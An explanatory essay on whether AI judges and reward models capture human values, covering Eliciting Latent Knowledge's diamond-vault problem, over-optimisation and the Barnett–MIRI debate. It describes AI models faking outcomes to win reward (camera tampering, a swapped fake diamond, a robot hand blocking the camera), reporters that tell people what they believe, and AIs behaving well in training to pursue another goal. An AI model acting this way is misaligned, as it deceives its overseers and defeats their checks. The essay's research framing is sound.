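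People care about what actually happens, but they can only rank outcomes by what they believe is happening. Wentworth models a person as choosing actions to maximise E[u(X)], where u is how much they value a situation X. X includes latent variables, which the person infers but never observes directly, such as whether a smiling stranger is really happy. The person's choices and ratings therefore depend only on their own estimate of u(X), and a model that learns to predict the ratings may learn that estimate instead of u.

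Better information would reduce this problem, but it can't solve another one that Wentworth describes. The variables in X belong to the person's picture of the world, which may be wrong. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do for them. An AI that adopts the person's picture inherits its mistakes, but one that uses a more accurate picture may find nothing that corresponds to what the person cares about.

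This part of the second premise is conceptual, because testing whether a model gives the right answer requires someone to first say what the right answer would be. It matters less for a concept like "clean table" than for one like "ghost". Wentworth accepts that some concepts, including "tree", refer to patterns that even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise.

### The diamond in the vault

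Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set aside such puzzles and ask about a plain fact. An AI controls the security system of a vault that contains a diamond, and works as follows:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. People can't follow the more complicated plans, but they can look at a predicted video and say whether the outcome seems good. A second model learns to predict these judgments.
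3. The AI searches through many plans and carries out the one with the best predicted judgment.

Some plans lead to a good video by protecting the diamond, and others by replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly in the latter cases, the predictor has to account for the fake or the tampering, so it must contain information that something is wrong. The developers therefore add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

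Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's inferences about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond in four invented cases.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
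|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photo over the lens | A crooked photo | No | No | No |
| The AI's plan swaps it for a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | None | No | Yes |

Both reporters match every label, so they have the same training loss, and more examples of the first three kinds would not distinguish them. They differ only in the last case, which the training data excludes because nobody watching could label it correctly.

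Labelling mistakes make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 videos because they miss something, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches 990.

A model judge fine-tuned on human verdicts is a reporter in this sense. If it has become a human simulator, a plan that fakes the diamond perfectly earns as much reward as one that protects it. The agent that held a robot hand between the camera and the ball had found a simple fake of this kind.

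Knowing more about people doesn't determine which reporter training will find. Pretraining on human text should make a model better at predicting what people would conclude, which is what the simulator needs. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same problem in a language model. If every answer in the training data is correct, a model that tells the truth and one that tells questioners what they believe fit the data equally well.

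### Attempts to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to collect data that would separate the two reporters, and find a counterexample to each.

**A person operates the vault**, tampers with the camera on purpose, and then labels the video knowing what happened. Suppose the software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer, but one that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks all 100, still matches the label.

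AI assistants could teach people enough to label cases they would otherwise misunderstand. But the predictor may still learn some things more efficiently than assistants can explain them, such as a fact about transistors that makes it possible to corrupt the camera's memory. A simulator of the best-informed people would miss an attack based on that fact.

**People adopt the best available model of the world.** They would search for the way of thinking that best predicts the videos and use it to label the data. In the worst case, that way of thinking has no concept of a diamond, so they can't use it to answer the question.

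The Alignment Research Center's report concludes that better data are not enough, and that the training method itself must favour the direct translator. The organization offered prizes for ideas, and its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, says that the problem is unsolved in the worst case, but that such cases may or may not come up in practice.

Some of the proposals tried to expose a human simulator by testing whether it also helped to predict people. The Center's *ELK prize results* argues that the simulator could be obfuscated so that it does poorly on those tests but still simulates people when it answers questions. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which looks for unusual mechanisms behind the model's predictions to try to distinguish cases where it predicts a safe diamond from cases where it predicts only the appearance of one.

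Real networks may behave better than the worst case suggests. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the most natural way for a reporter to answer is to translate what the predictor has already computed. This is close to Wentworth's hope that training will use a concept the network already has. Logic shows that both reporters fit the same data, but experiments are needed to find out which one training tends to produce, and the result could differ from one network to another.

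### Searching for high scores

Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about the third premise much earlier. Hibbard had proposed an AI that learns to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard replied that a superintelligent AI would recognise expressions better than people do, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it.

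Hibbard's reply is an early form of the third premise, that a good enough judge won't make silly mistakes. One result gives this some support: a simulated robot learned to kneel only when the largest of four CLIP models supplied the reward. But training pushes an agent toward whatever scores highest, so the judge also has to be right about cases it has never been shown. Donald Hobson makes this point in a comment on *Alignment By Default*. In the training data, human values may correlate with smiles, dopamine and presses of the reward button, and a concept that mixes these up can look accurate until an agent optimises for it.

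*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* adds that the outcomes that seem best may not be good, because effort spent on appearance is unavailable for the task itself. Suppose the wiping robot has ten minutes, and a judge's score rises by 1 for each minute of cleaning and by 2 for each minute spent on flowers, flattering light and a well-placed cloth. Ten minutes of cleaning scores 10, while ten minutes of decoration scores 20 and removes no crumbs. In ordinary homes, the tables that look best are probably also the cleanest, so a test on photographs of ordinary tables would not reveal the problem.

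Wentworth accepts a version of this objection. He says his approach fails if training reaches the true optimum of its objective, and that the concept of human values is a useful proxy only when optimisation is weak or data are limited. The third premise is therefore an empirical claim about a particular amount of optimisation pressure. Even moderate pressure may be too much for some judges. In the CriticHack experiment, a reward model that had looked accurate made both success and opening the wrong drawer more common.

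In a comment on Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik grants that language models already care about people's preferences to some extent, but doubts that this would survive much stronger optimisation. He would be more optimistic if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) without separate input and output filters. This test seems relevant to judges too, because jailbreaking is also a search for inputs that make a model go wrong.

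### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Much of the discussion under Barnett's post is about what MIRI had worried about. Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He thinks it is hard to get human values into an AI's preferences, and that getting them into its predictions does little or nothing to help. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes instilling them as preferences harder and more dangerous.

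Barnett answered that he had never attributed the view about prediction to MIRI. His evidence was that MIRI's researchers had also described specifying values as difficult. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett reads this as a story about a badly specified goal.

A reply on MIRI's side is that the example was meant to show how hard it is to define a preference over whole states of the world that gets even a small task done without serious side effects. It was never about an AI that misunderstands the word "fill". A critic could answer that developers now train models to do limited tasks without writing down any such preference.

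Another commenter wrote a summary of Barnett's position that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. It said that a very short program can now point to roughly human values, because it only has to call GPT and ask what is good. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that a program could just as well dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Since nobody thinks telephones solved part of the alignment problem, he asked what GPT-4 adds.

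A model judge is a much more practical source of reward than a person consulted by phone, who is slow and doesn't have the context. The model can read the full record of what an agent did and judge every attempt in a long training run. But its verdicts are not more accurate just because they are easy to get.

MIRI's defenders also argued that an AI's preferences should be harder to get right than its beliefs. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but nothing similar happens when it has the wrong preferences. One reply was that training can correct preferences just as strongly, since developers can penalise any behaviour they dislike. The counterargument was that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well in training because it believes that doing so serves that goal, and would then earn the same reward as an AI with the intended goal.

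This disagreement goes beyond the choice of reward function. A judge doesn't need to have clean tables as a goal to supply a reward, as long as its verdicts are right. An agent trained on correct verdicts could still learn the wrong goal (goal misgeneralisation), as could one trained on a ground-truth reward. Barnett may therefore be right that good verdicts have become easier to get, while Yudkowsky is right that they don't determine what the trained agent will pursue.

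Some commenters doubt that the distinction is so clear in current models. One asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Another pointed out that for a system whose output is text, predicting a helpful answer and giving one are basically the same.

Yudkowsky also disputes that a designer should want moral verdicts from the model. He would rather give a powerful AI goals such as having a low impact or accepting correction, which he says are missing from the training data because people don't have them. A commenter replied that people do write about these ideas, so a language model can learn them too. Yudkowsky conceded that language models are a small reason for optimism, but he thinks the difficulty of understanding what happens inside neural networks outweighs it.

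### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Optimists have become more confident as models have improved. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey their intentions and preferences to a computer, which nobody could do ten years ago. It concludes that researchers should re-examine arguments about AI risk from before about 2022, because many of them were based on the assumption that this was impossible.

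Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), arguing that AI systems are basically coming to want what their users intend. He says he is fairly, but not fully, convinced. Part of his evidence is the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which he considers so strongly aligned that it resists attempts to make it harmful. He also co-authored the paper on heavy-tailed reward errors, so he is familiar with how optimisation can go wrong.

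*No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in Transformer, reports that the first premise has also gained support inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that models inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, relies on the model's ability to understand such ideas.

A commenter on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, a related discussion, gives a less flattering explanation for good behaviour. Developers reward models for text that sounds good to human raters, which can produce a bullshitter that doesn't intend to mislead but isn't firmly committed to accuracy either. Such a model is the human simulator again, and in ordinary conversations it would be hard to tell apart from an honest model.

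Most of this newer evidence comes from conversations, where people can usually tell whether an answer is good. It supports the first two premises for everyday requests, but provides little information about an agent that trains for a long time with a model's judgments as its reward.

It is easier to check Barnett's forecast that near-future systems would judge outcomes from images about as reliably as people. The results on Liang and colleagues' robot videos fit the forecast for identifying successful attempts, but not for noticing when a robot loses progress.
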